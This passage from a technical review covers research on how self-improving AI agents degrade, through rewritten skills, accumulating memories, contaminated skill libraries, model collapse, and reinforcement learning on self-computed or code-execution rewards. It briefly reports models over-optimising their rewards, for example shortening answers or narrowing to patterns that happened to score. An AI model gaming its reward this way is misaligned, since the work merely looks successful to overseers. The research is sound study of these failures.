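If the evaluator accepts a bad change, the damage depends on how completely the platform can reverse it. Wang and Qi compared an agent's results on the same tasks before a change and after its removal. Two runs of an unchanged agent agreed on 95% of tasks. Restoring a saved copy of the old prompt also gave 95%, so the old behaviour returned as closely as the test could measure. This was expected, since the text was identical, but it provides a baseline for changes that are harder to reverse.

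In the harder case, the researchers hid the old prompt and asked the system to write an edit that would reverse the change. Its three attempts agreed with the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for an unchanged agent in the same test. The gate rejected all three. Because the attempts were close rewrites of one another, they are weak evidence about regenerated prompts in general. The study also did not test weight updates, though a model fine-tuned without a saved checkpoint is the most likely real example of a lost old version.

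Even a perfect restoration does not undo the results produced while a change was live. On average, each of three admitted changes altered the results of 17% of tasks while it was live, beyond the normal variation between runs. Across the three, 18 results went from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail, so the average pass rate barely changed, but individual customers could have received a different outcome.

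Being able to reverse a bad change reduces the harm it does, which moves the boundary in the first calculation. If quick removal cuts that harm to a quarter, expected progress at p = 0.1 rises from −0.10 to +0.035. But someone first has to notice that the change was bad. Since the evaluator has just approved it, the warning has to come from another source, such as customer complaints or a person regularly checking random cases.

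## Skills and memories that get worse as they are rewritten or accumulated

An agent can get worse even when its model's weights don't change, because much of what it knows about its job is stored in text files of skills and notes from earlier tasks. Agents edit these files when a tool changes, a skill gets too long, or a task goes badly. A single edit rarely looks harmful, but over many rounds the files can lose the details that made them useful or fill up with bad advice.

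### Thirty rewrites without feedback

Some agents revise their skills without testing the result, as Nous Research's Hermes Agent does by default. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, examines the effects of this practice. The researchers gave each of six models an expert-written skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, and asked it to find problems and improve the skill. The model saw no tasks, results or judgments. It kept revising its own latest version for thirty rounds. An agent running on the same model used the resulting skills.

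The main test was SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks in fields from finance to software engineering and programs that check the results. With the original skills, the six agents passed 40.2% of the tasks on average. The pass rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 lower after five and 14.6 lower after thirty. The drop after thirty rewrites ranged from 10.3 to 23.0 points across the agents. On LogicBench, a set of logic questions, thirty rewrites lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as without a skill. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models score without a skill.

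Each agent attempted each SkillsBench task only once, so the individual figures are noisy. The largest loss, 23.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, was partly due to chance, and it fell to an average of 13.0 points when the researchers ran every task at least sixteen times. Repeated runs also lowered GPT-6.1-Sol's loss slightly, from 12.6 to 11.5 points. With both corrections, the average loss for the six agents is about 13 points.

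GPT-5.6-Luna scored lower with the rewritten skills in all 16 full evaluations, so the decline itself is clear. It solved 14 tasks at least once with the expert's skill but never in 16 attempts with the rewritten one, while the reverse was true of only two tasks.

The damage was worse when the text contained a company's rules. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop by following a written policy. With the original policies, GPT-5.6-Luna passed 64.0% of the tasks and GPT-6.1-Sol passed 72.6%. After thirty rewrites, their pass rates fell to 25.6% and 18.9%. The test covered only two policies, so the size of the drop may not be typical. But a model can't work out from general knowledge that a particular shop takes back shoes for 30 days and headphones for 14, so once a rewrite drops such a rule, the agent has to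 guess.

### Drift toward the model's prior

A model that rewrites a skill without feedback can draw only on the skill and on what it already knows about the topic, which Guo and colleagues call the model's *prior*. To sample this prior, they had each model write ten skills from the one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's version.

The researchers then split the expert skills into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. For each item, a language-model judge counted how many of the ten self-written skills contained the same content, and checked whether the item survived the rewriting with its full meaning. The researchers classed an item as outside the prior if none of the ten contained it. Averaged over all models and the three main benchmarks, 23.1% of the items outside the prior survived thirty rewrites, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten.

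The researchers' checks supported the classification. When GPT-5.6-Luna wrote thirty more skills per topic, items missing from the first ten appeared in only 1.1% of the new ones. Two other judges also found a large gap in survival. The original judge reported no losses when it was given the original skill in place of the rewritten one.

Content the model would not have written itself disappears partly because the model cannot put it back. Suppose that every rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping any given line, and that a dropped line has a 25% chance per rewrite of returning if the model would have written it anyway, but no chance otherwise. After thirty rewrites, 83% of the lines the model would have written are present, but only 21% of the expert's own. These figures are close to the real ones, even though the example assumes that both kinds of line are equally likely to be dropped.

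Real rewrites were also more likely to drop the expert's own content. On SkillsBench, the first rewrite dropped 49.5% of the items outside the prior and 23.0% of the others. After thirty rounds, 6% of the dropped items outside the prior had returned, compared with 30% of the other items dropped in that first rewrite.

Having a different model rewrite the skills is unlikely to help much, because models have similar gaps. On average, 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's, compared with the 48% expected if the gaps were unrelated. Both GPT models still did worse with each other's rewrites than with the original skills.

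The share of surviving items does not predict how much an individual agent loses. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 52% of the items outside its prior and lost 17.4 points, while GPT-5.6-Luna kept only 20% and lost 3.6. A medical calculation may depend on a single coefficient, so which lines survive probably matters more than how many. GPT-5.6-Luna could also search the web while rewriting. In a separate comparison, it lost 4.3 points with web search and 7.0 without.

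### Putting the lost lines back

Rewriting also changes a skill's wording and order, so the loss of expert content might not explain the lower pass rate. To test this, Guo and colleagues took the skills from round thirty, removed any distorted versions of lost items, and put some of the original items back.

| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
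| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Lost items outside the prior restored | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| Other lost items restored | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| All lost items restored | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

*Average pass rates of the six agents.*

On SkillsBench, restoring the lost items outside the prior recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the other lost items. However, the published counts and loss rates imply that about 1.8 times as many lost items were outside the prior as inside it, so these two versions differ in the number of items restored as well as the kind.

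Repeated runs with the two GPT models are more convincing. Restoring the items outside the prior recovered 10.4 and 7.9 points, while restoring the others recovered 3.2 and 2.9. The items outside the prior therefore accounted for about three times as much recovery, though there were roughly one and a half times as many of them.

The researchers also ran the reverse test, deleting nearly a quarter of the text from the original skills. They compared deleting only items outside the prior with deleting the same number of words from other items. The first deletion lowered the two GPT models' pass rate by an average of 4.6 points, while the second raised it by 0.6. They ran each task once. GPT-5.6-Luna's score has a standard deviation of about 4 points between evaluations of the same skill, and if GPT-6.1-Sol's score varies as much, chance would produce a gap this large between the two deletions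 about one time in five. The deletion test is therefore weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the restoration test.

Even with all the lost items restored, the SkillsBench pass rate was still 4.4 points below the original. Text that the rewrites added may explain some of the gap. Some restored items also had to go at the end of the skill because their old place no longer existed.

### Marking a skill instead of rewriting it

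Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called SkillDiff, which keeps the expert's skill word for word. It uses the ten self-written skills to find the items outside the model's prior and tags each one "FOCUS", with about 31 tags per skill. It also adds a short note at the top with an instruction to carry the tagged items into the agent's plan as written.

Tagging lines in skills with SkillDiff raised the SkillsBench pass rate of all six agents, by an average of 4.8 points over untagged skills. GPT-5.6-Luna gained 12.6 points, and the others gained between 1.1 (a single task) and 5.7. If the tags had no effect and each agent were equally likely to go up or down, all six would go up one time in 64. The tags therefore probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain; without GPT-5.6-Luna, the average gain is 3.2 points. There was no comparison with tags on randomly chosen lines, which would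 have shown whether it matters which lines the agent focuses on.

SkillDiff can't update an outdated skill. For that, the researchers suggest letting the model edit everything except items it would be unlikely to write unprompted. This would protect the expert's knowledge, but also old version numbers and discontinued commands.

### Memories rewritten after every task

Giving the model correct answers doesn't necessarily prevent the decline. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that turn their experience into general lessons and revise those lessons as new tasks arrive. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 received the correct solution to every puzzle it was learning from. On 33 ARC-AGI-style puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples, its accuracy fell from 55.1% after the first round of updates to 38.5% after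 the tenth, averaged over ten runs. Its accuracy without any memory was 58.5%.

The researchers then limited what the model could do in each update. The following figures are for GPT-5.4 after 400 updates, each based on one puzzle:

| What the model does with its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, with the older ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
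| Only adds lessons, without seeing the older ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the solved puzzles and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The first and last figures are averages over ten runs, and the others have no published error estimates. Accuracy without memory was 38.6%, so even the rewritten lessons helped somewhat. But the more an update could alter or build on earlier lessons, the less useful the memory was. Accuracy was 20 points higher when the model added lessons without seeing the older ones, which suggests that mistakes in old lessons carry over into new ones. With eight puzzles per update, however, hiding the older lessons lowered accuracy slightly. Without access to what it had already written, the model accumulated almost five times as many entries.

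Updates based on one task at a time can also change a skill back and forth. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes an agent that kept editing its rule for extracting numbers from documents, each time in response to a real case. It first learned to keep the unit in answers like "10 mg", then to drop units the question already stated, and later changed the rule again for currencies. A spreadsheet skill in the same study grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for particular cells such as C4:F6.

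Whether feedback helps may depend on where it comes from. In *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised its skills over four rounds. Accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply when the model only reviewed its own attempts, but it kept rising when the model could question a teacher with access to human-written skills. This experiment covered one model and three office tasks. In the main comparison, which had six models and fewer rounds, skills written with a teacher's help did slightly worse on average than self-reviewed ones (27.5% against 31.1%).

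### A library that only grows

An agent can make its skill library worse by adding too many skills, even if it never rewrites any. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, researchers at Tencent had an agent attempt 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and write new skills based on its attempts. One version of the agent added every new skill to its library, apart from duplicates, and loaded the whole library into its prompt for the next round. Another version used a gate to decide which skills to add.

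| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills without a gate | 35 | 68 | 105 | 141 | 179 |
| Pass@1 without a gate | 48% | 60% | 62% | 52% | 50% |
| Skills with the gate | 5 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 37 |
| Pass@1 with the gate | 52% | 58% | 62% | 68% | 72% |

The agent solved 46% with three general skills written by hand, so the ungated agent gained 16 points over this baseline and then lost 12 of them.

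The researchers call the harm from added skills *contamination*. Let M be the current library and R(M, τ) the agent's success rate on task τ when it uses that library. The gain from adding a set of skills A is

g(A, τ) = R(M ∪ A, τ) − R(M, τ)

where M ∪ A is the library with the new skills included. A single skill s is *individually* contaminating on a task if g({s}, τ) is negative. Contamination is *combined* if two skills a and b do no harm separately, so that g({a}, τ) and g({b}, τ) are both at least zero, but g({a, b}, τ) is negative.

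Suppose the shop agent answers 60% of delivery questions correctly. Adding a skill that requires it to check the warehouse database before promising a date raises this to 62%. Adding instead a skill that requires it to reply within one step raises it to 61%. With both skills, the agent can't follow one without breaking the other, and its success rate falls to 54%, six points below where it started. Testing skills one at a time would never reveal this conflict, and testing every pair in a library of 179 skills would mean testing 15,931 pairs.

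These definitions apply to one task at a time. A skill that helps with ten tasks and hurts one counts as contaminating for that one, so finding contaminating skills doesn't prove that the library would be better without them.

### How later skills inherit errors

The agent sees its whole library when it writes new skills, so a mistake in an old skill can reappear in a new one. In the Tencent experiment, a skill for resolving conflicts in git, a program that tracks changes to code, entered the library in round 3. In round 4 the agent based two more skills on it, one for merging and one for rebasing. When the researchers deleted the original, the other two remained, and the agent kept failing four of the seven git tasks in a separate test set.

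Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, had already found that agents that store past answers as examples can inherit errors from them. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent copied the stored answer, right or wrong. If it then saved the copy, the error could spread further. An agent that answered questions about medical records scored 16.9% with a fixed set of correct examples, 13.0% when it also saved every answer it gave, and 38.9% when it saved only answers that matched the known solution. A driving agent's scores followed the same order, at 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%. The choice made little difference for an agent that detects network attacks.

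An imperfect evaluator filtered answers less reliably. When a language model decided which answers to save, the medical agent improved to 31.4%, but the driving agent did worse than if it had saved nothing, reaching 37.0%.

Accumulated skills don't always make an agent worse. In *SkillFlow*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that added, revised and deleted skills as they worked through groups of related tasks, with feedback from a grader. Six models improved, by up to 8.4 points, and one stayed the same. Of the four that declined, three each solved one fewer of the 166 tasks, and GPT-5.3 Codex fell by 6.0 points. They found that a wrong skill often misled the agent for the rest of a group, and that models differed more in their ability to repair bad skills than in their ability to write skills.

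The results also show that the advice to keep raw records instead of lessons does not always hold. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that gained most, scored 71.1% with its skills and 62.7% without them, but only 51.0% when Zhao and colleagues put its full history into the prompt.

### The gate that reached 72%

The Tencent gate keeps each new skill out of the agent's prompt until the skill has passed two stages. In the first stage, a program checks the skill's format, the agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, and a language model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. A skill moves to the second stage only if it passes all three checks, and it passes the task check only if the agent's success rate is no lower with the skill than without it.

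The second stage looks for combined contamination. Starting with no skills, it repeatedly adds the skill that most improves the agent's joint score on the 14 tasks, and stops when no remaining skill helps. After five rounds, the agent was using 37 skills and solved 72% of the 50 learning tasks.

The researchers then removed one part of the gate at a time. The final pass rate was 62% without the trial on held-out tasks, 64% without the second stage, 68% without the language-model review and 70% without the format check. Without the second stage, 21 more skills entered the library and the pass rate fell by 8 points, although all of those skills had passed the individual checks.

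Combined contamination would explain that fall, but so would individual checks that fail to catch bad skills. If the agent attempts each of the 14 tasks three times, the measured change in success rate can have a standard deviation of up to 11 points from chance alone. A skill that lowers the true success rate by 5 points could then pass about a third of the time.

### How solid is the peak?

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* calls the peak at 105 skills a phase transition, but a single curve with five points can't establish one by the criteria physicists use. Even the evidence for a peak is thin. The fall from 62% to 50% is a difference of six tasks, and the 95% intervals are about 30 points wide and overlap. The researchers concede that comparisons between single rounds are too weak, and rely instead on the shapes of the curves with and without the gate. Five scores in random order would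 rise to a single peak and then fall about 12% of the time, but they would rise in every round, as the scores with the gate did, less than 1% of the time. The evidence for steady improvement with the gate is therefore stronger than the evidence for a peak without it.

The location of the peak is also unclear. The published results by difficulty level add up to 62% for round 2 and 60% for round 3, the reverse of the published totals. If the results by level are right, the peak came at 68 skills.

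All these scores come from tasks the agent had learned from, and the researchers describe them as an optimistic upper bound. On 25 tasks set aside for a final test, the gated library raised the pass rate from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks. In percentage points, that is less than half the gain on the learning tasks. The same library also helped four other models pass two to four more tasks each. These comparisons are between the gated library and the three handwritten skills, so they don't show whether the ungated library got worse at unfamiliar tasks.

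Results differed on a second benchmark of 200 tasks that each require one command. The agent scored 57.5% with the handwritten skills, 65.5% with the ungated library of 179 skills and 69.0% with the gated one. The supposedly contaminated ungated library was clearly better than the few handwritten skills, and its 3.5-point deficit against the gated library could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that short tasks use too few skills for errors to build up.

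The decline in rounds 4 and 5 may have come from crowding instead of inherited errors. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to pick the right skill from libraries of different sizes. The fitted accuracy curves fall to half their maximum at 84 and 92 skills, close to the Tencent peak. In *Skill-Use* (2026), accuracy instead dropped when the library grew from one skill to ten, then changed little up to thirty. In most of the failures, the agent used no skill at all.

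A large library doesn't have to hurt performance, however. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), agents browsed a library of skills taken from human-made videos, code and articles. Their scores rose with the size of the library and levelled off at around 200 skills. Even agents given randomly picked skills averaged 58.0%, compared with 57.3% for agents without skills.

Prompt length alone is also an unlikely cause. When Zhang and colleagues padded a prompt with irrelevant puzzles to about 790,000 tokens (pieces of words), accuracy fell by less than four points. But skills can give an agent conflicting instructions, which the puzzles did not. An experimenter could separate the effects of crowding and inheritance by building two skill libraries of equal size, one written with access to the older skills and one without.

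### Would an old copy undo the damage?

The Tencent researchers also describe contamination as irreversible, based on an attempt to repair the ungated library after round 5, when the pass rate had fallen 12.3 points, from 62.3% to 50.0%. Removing eight harmful source skills recovered 1.7 points, or about one task. Removing all their descendants as well brought the total recovery to 6.7 points, although a real system wouldn't normally have the records needed to identify the descendants. The researchers conclude that nothing done afterwards can recover the remaining 5.6 points.

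That conclusion doesn't follow, because the ungated library only grows, so all 105 skills from round 3 are still in it at round 5. Deleting the 74 skills added since then would restore the round-3 library exactly. The model hasn't changed either, so the agent should perform as it did in round 3, apart from noise. The rollback experiment did not include this option, which requires only a saved copy or a date on each skill. When Wang and Qi restored a saved prompt on Uniphore's platform, the agent's old behaviour returned, as closely as they could measure.

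Removing descendants may have worked less well because it also removes good skills. The researchers define a descendant as any skill written while the source was in the agent's view. The agent always had the whole library in view, so this definition, taken literally, covers every skill from every later round. Chance may also explain some of the missing 5.6 points, because round 3 had the best of five noisy scores and would probably score a little lower if retested.

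If the old library were restored, the agent would lose anything useful it had learned in rounds 4 and 5. Any bad skills already present in round 3 would remain, and without a gate the library could decline again in the same way. Someone would also have to identify the best round, preferably using tasks the agent had not learned from. The restored agent would still solve only about 62% of the tasks, ten percentage points fewer than the gated one.

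The damage can be permanent if nobody keeps the old version. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), an agent with limited space for skills deletes the least used ones, and when the mix of tasks changes, it loses previously useful skills. When a model overwrites an expert's skill, it destroys the only copy of whatever the model didn't already know, and further rewrites almost never bring it back. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes a system that avoids this with unit tests for each revision and a rollback step. The expert skills in SkillsBench average 965 words, so keeping all thirty versions of one would take less storage than a typical photograph.

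## Training a model repeatedly on its own attempts

Saving old versions of a model's weights takes more space than saving old skill files, but it is still practical. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Removing a single bad lesson is a harder problem than storage. An engineer can delete an instruction about refunds from a skill file and keep the one about delivery dates. Nobody can edit weights this way, because training changes many parameters at once and all of the model's answers depend on the same parameters.

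Training a model on one task can improve its performance on others. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on individual mathematics problems for which the training mostly rewarded wrong answers. The model still began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. But a training step meant for one task can also damage performance on others, and undoing the damage by restoring an old checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) discards everything the model has learned since.

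Training a model on its own attempts can make it worse in several ways. In *model collapse*, the model loses variety because each round's data contain only what the previous version produced. The shop agent, for example, might stop handling rare requests such as gift returns from abroad. In *over-optimisation*, the model trains so hard on one reward that its behaviour narrows and its true performance falls. The agent might settle on one stock reply that its grader scores highly. In *forgetting*, learning one thing overwrites another, so the agent might get better at refunds and worse at delivery dates. All of these lower the pass rate, and most experiments don't measure enough to tell them apart.

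### How generated data lose variety

If 1% of the shop's requests are gift returns from abroad, and a new model learns from 100 requests generated by the old one, there is a 37% chance that the 100 include none. In that case the new model gives such requests a probability of zero, and so does every later model trained on its output.

Shumailov and colleagues were the first to formalise this effect, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), and they demonstrated it in OPT-125m, a small language model. They traced it to three sources of error: the samples are finite, the model can't represent the data exactly, and training doesn't find the best fit. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) points out that most research on the subject has studied loops that train only on generated data.

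The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (April 2024), reports that collapse does not occur if the original data stay in the training set and each round's generated data are added to it. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a version of this for linear regression. The expected error stays bounded if all the data accumulate, but the error grows without limit if each round's data replace the previous round's.

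A simplified case shows why. Suppose that fitting the model to one round's data adds an independent error with variance 1. With replacement, the variance after n rounds is n. With accumulation, round n supplies only 1/n of the data, so its error is n times smaller and adds only 1/n² to the variance. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the variance is 100 with replacement and 1.63 with accumulation. Accumulation limits the damage, but it doesn't make the model better than it was after the first round.

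The dispute in 2026 is mostly about how much original data a loop needs. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that findings on mixed data conflict, since a small share of generated data does serious harm in some experiments while collapse never happens in others. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that the necessary amount of human data is larger than earlier work implied, and that adding a small fixed share each round is not enough. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), collapse also depends on the quality of the first model and on how the amount of data changes from round to round. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can even train entirely on generated data without collapsing if the model generating that data has a stable source of its own.

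*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that researchers have no agreed definition of model collapse. This explains part of the disagreement, because how soon collapse occurs depends on the definition. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that it typically appears within a few generations when too little fresh data comes in. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of the term, instead calculates how long a simple model takes to lose all its variety. With D samples per round and N equally likely outcomes, the expected number of rounds is proportional to D log N, which means millions of rounds when each has a million samples. Rare outcomes disappear much sooner, so a user could notice the loss long before the collapse is total.

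Self-improvement loops usually add an evaluator, which selects the outputs that the model trains on. This selection adds outside information, and the strict filters that Zhou and colleagues used on video games let a model improve on its own output. Selection can also reduce variety faster than chance would, because it consistently favours some answers.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

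He and colleagues studied rewards that a model can calculate without an answer key. In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered each mathematics problem several times and received a reward for every answer that agreed with the majority. Early in training, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems matched or exceeded that of a model trained with the correct answers. After that, its answers to each problem kept becoming more consistent while its accuracy fell.

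The researchers tried five such rewards, and how the model went wrong depended on the reward. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its parts. This product tends to be higher for short answers because they have fewer parts, so the model's answers became too short. Two rewards for low uncertainty led to repetitive text. Careful tuning delayed the decline, but even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

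Majority voting mostly reinforces the answer that is already most common, which helps when that answer is right. The other rewards have a similar effect. When He and colleagues used one of the uncertainty rewards to train the model separately on each of 25 problems, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three. On the other 22, it became more confident in its original answer.

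More training data made collapse more likely. Training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which every problem has two possible answers. The preference for one answer over the other on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ is specific to problem i, v is shared by all the problems, and λ measures how strongly v affects each answer. The shared part might be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Training on any problem changes v, but only training on problem i changes uᵢ. With more problems, each uᵢ gets a smaller share of the training and settles more slowly, while v can still grow as fast as before. If v becomes large before the individual preferences have settled, it overrides them, and the model gives the same answer to every problem.

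In Ding's simulations, the collapse begins when

λ²N · ln(F\*/F₀) ≈ 2.6

where N is the number of problems and F is the average push towards the favoured answer. If the model votes with three samples and chooses its favoured answer with probability p, then F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). F₀ is the push at the start of training, and F\* is the maximum, about 0.096, which occurs at p = 79%. Take λ = 0.1 as an example. A model that starts with p = 60% collapses when it trains on more than about 370 problems, and one that starts with p = 70% can train on about 1,900. Above 79%, the model predicts no collapse for any number of problems.

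Ding also used majority voting to train a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory is not yet useful for forecasting, because its predictions from the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

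### A coding model that rose and fell

Performance can also collapse when the evaluator is stronger than a majority vote. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a study at Meta, a program ran the model's code and scored it 1 or 0. In one 200-step run on competitive-programming tasks, pass@1 (the share of tasks solved with a single attempt each) for Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps but was close to zero by step 200.

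The tasks and the reward stayed the same throughout, so a switch to new tasks can't explain the fall. Lin attributes it to over-optimisation, in which training first strengthens the model's existing good habits, then narrows its solutions around patterns that happened to earn rewards. Lin did not track how varied the solutions were, so the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

Lin then ran chains of ten training campaigns, each up to 20 steps long and starting from a model saved in the previous campaign. Lin compared three alternatives with a baseline, REINFORCE, a simple method that makes successful attempts more likely. *Early stopping* carries forward the best checkpoint instead of the last, and ends the next campaign about three steps after the previous one's peak. *Between-campaign memory* uses the difference between each campaign's final and peak scores to determine whether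 to continue as before, run a shorter trial or reject the result. *GRPO* changes the training itself by scoring each attempt against the average for its problem, as Rad and colleagues did.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% (2.1 to 9.5), 5 chains | 11.8% (5.2 to 18.3), 5 chains |
| REINFORCE with memory | 9.5% (6.3 to 12.7), 5 chains | 13.8% (2.8 to 27.3), 5 chains |
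| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2%, 5 chains | 22.2% (14.1 to 28.0), 3 chains |
| GRPO | 6.8%, 4 or 5 chains | 20.7% (15.7 to 25.1), 5 chains |
| GRPO with memory | 4.7%, 4 or 5 chains | 20.4% (10.9 to 28.6), 5 chains |
| GRPO with early stopping | Not tested | 17.0% (0.0 to 28.1), 3 chains |

*Average pass@1 at the end of ten campaigns, with 95% intervals where Lin gives them. Lin is inconsistent about the number of GRPO chains for the smaller model.*

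Lin's strongest claim for memory is that it improved on REINFORCE with the smaller model, with an interval of 0.4 to 8.9 points for the gain. The gains in the five pairs of chains were 11.1, 10.2, 1.7, 1.7 and −1.6 points. Lin resampled these five numbers to calculate the interval, which tends to make it too narrow, and an ordinary t-test on them gives a p-value of about 0.14. With the larger model, memory made little difference, while early stopping and GRPO both look better than plain REINFORCE.

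None of these methods produced a lasting improvement in the larger model, which scored 25.0% before any training. Early stopping came closest to that score, perhaps because it trained the model least. Lin counted about 51 steps over the whole chain with early stopping and 165 with plain REINFORCE.

Results on a second test set make the decline less certain. After five campaigns of REINFORCE, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.3% on the first set, far below the 37.7% of an untrained model with 32 billion parameters. On the second set, it scored 41.5%, above the larger model's 34.2%. Lin gives no score for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model on the second set, so it isn't possible to tell whether training helped there.

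Lin also tried penalising the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. In a separate test of three 50-step campaigns, the model finished at 6%, 75% and 22% without the penalty. It finished at 7%, 10% and 8% with a constant penalty, and at 0%, 6% and 0% with a growing one. Lin suggests that the penalty tied the model to a copy that had already deteriorated.

### Why GRPO left the gap open

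In the average campaign with REINFORCE, the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 34.3% and ended at 16.6%. With GRPO it peaked at 36.9% and ended at 20.4%. It fell about 17 points from its peak with both methods.

GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE built up from one campaign to the next. Both methods ended the first campaign at an average of 19%. Over the last five campaigns, the average final score was 22% with GRPO and 16% with REINFORCE.

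This may be because the two methods treat easy problems differently. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, REINFORCE still makes those exact solutions more likely, which narrows the model's behaviour without teaching it anything new. GRPO doesn't change the model in that case, because no attempt is better than the average. When only some attempts succeed, both methods push the model towards the successful ones, so a campaign with GRPO can still push it too far. Lin did not test this explanation, and changed a second training setting along with the scoring.

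Some of the gap may be noise. Lin calculates it by subtracting the last score from the highest of up to 20 single-step scores. If the model never changed, but its measured score varied with a standard deviation of 9 points, the average gap would still be about 17 points. Sudden drops would also be common, so Lin's finding that 78% of the typical fall came in a single step is weak evidence of a phase transition.

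The single-step scores appear very noisy. Lin restarted training from two checkpoints of the 200-step run, one from the peak and one from after the collapse. The first campaign started at 63% and ended at 81%, while the second started at 41% and ended at zero. Their average scores were 27% and 24%, much closer than their final scores. Lin's comparisons don't include an unchanged model, whose scores would show how much of the gap is noise.

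Because GRPO did not seem to close the gap, Lin predicted that adding early stopping would help. Early stopping raised the final score by 2.7 points in one chain and 3.7 in another. The third chain still scored about 33% after nine campaigns but zero after the tenth.

### Code models trained on their own code

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models without rewards, having each imitate programs it had written. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a gate selected 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers trained the model on those.

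Some gates applied outside rules. One accepted any program that compiled, meaning it had no Python syntax errors, and another rejected short or repetitive programs. Other gates used the model's own assessments, keeping either the quarter of the programs that the model rated most clearly "good" or the quarter that were most predictable to it.

| Model | Before training | No gate | Outside gate | Self-applied gate |
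|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

*Percentage of tasks solved on HumanEval+ / MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems, after five rounds. For each type of gate, the table shows the one with the best final HumanEval+ score.*

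Every model ended far below its starting point. Gates often slowed the decline on HumanEval+, but on MBPP+ they often made it worse. StarCoder2-3B, for example, solved 17.2% of the MBPP+ problems without a gate and at most 11.4% with any of the four.

Small differences between gates could be chance, though the drops from the starting scores are much too large for that. Song and colleagues say they sampled 200 answers per problem, but every published HumanEval+ score matches a whole number of problems out of 164, which suggests one answer per problem. In that case, SantaCoder solved five more problems with the self-applied gate (10.4%) than with no gate (7.3%).

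The compile gate could not stop the decline because it checks whether a program compiles, not whether it is correct. If a model writes 30% correct programs, 60% that compile but give wrong answers, and 10% that don't compile, the gate removes the last group and raises the correct share from 30% to 33%. Once nearly all of the model's programs compile, the gate removes almost nothing and can't offset new errors in later rounds.

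Compiling is a low standard even for validity. Song and colleagues ran 500 programs from the tenth round of a longer experiment that used this gate, and counted 89.4% as passing. Only 11.4% of the 500 ran without any error. Another 78.0% stopped because they could not import something they needed, which the researchers did not count as a failure.

A self-applied gate can lose its effect for a different reason. The chance that program c enters the next training set is proportional to

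p(c) · r(c)

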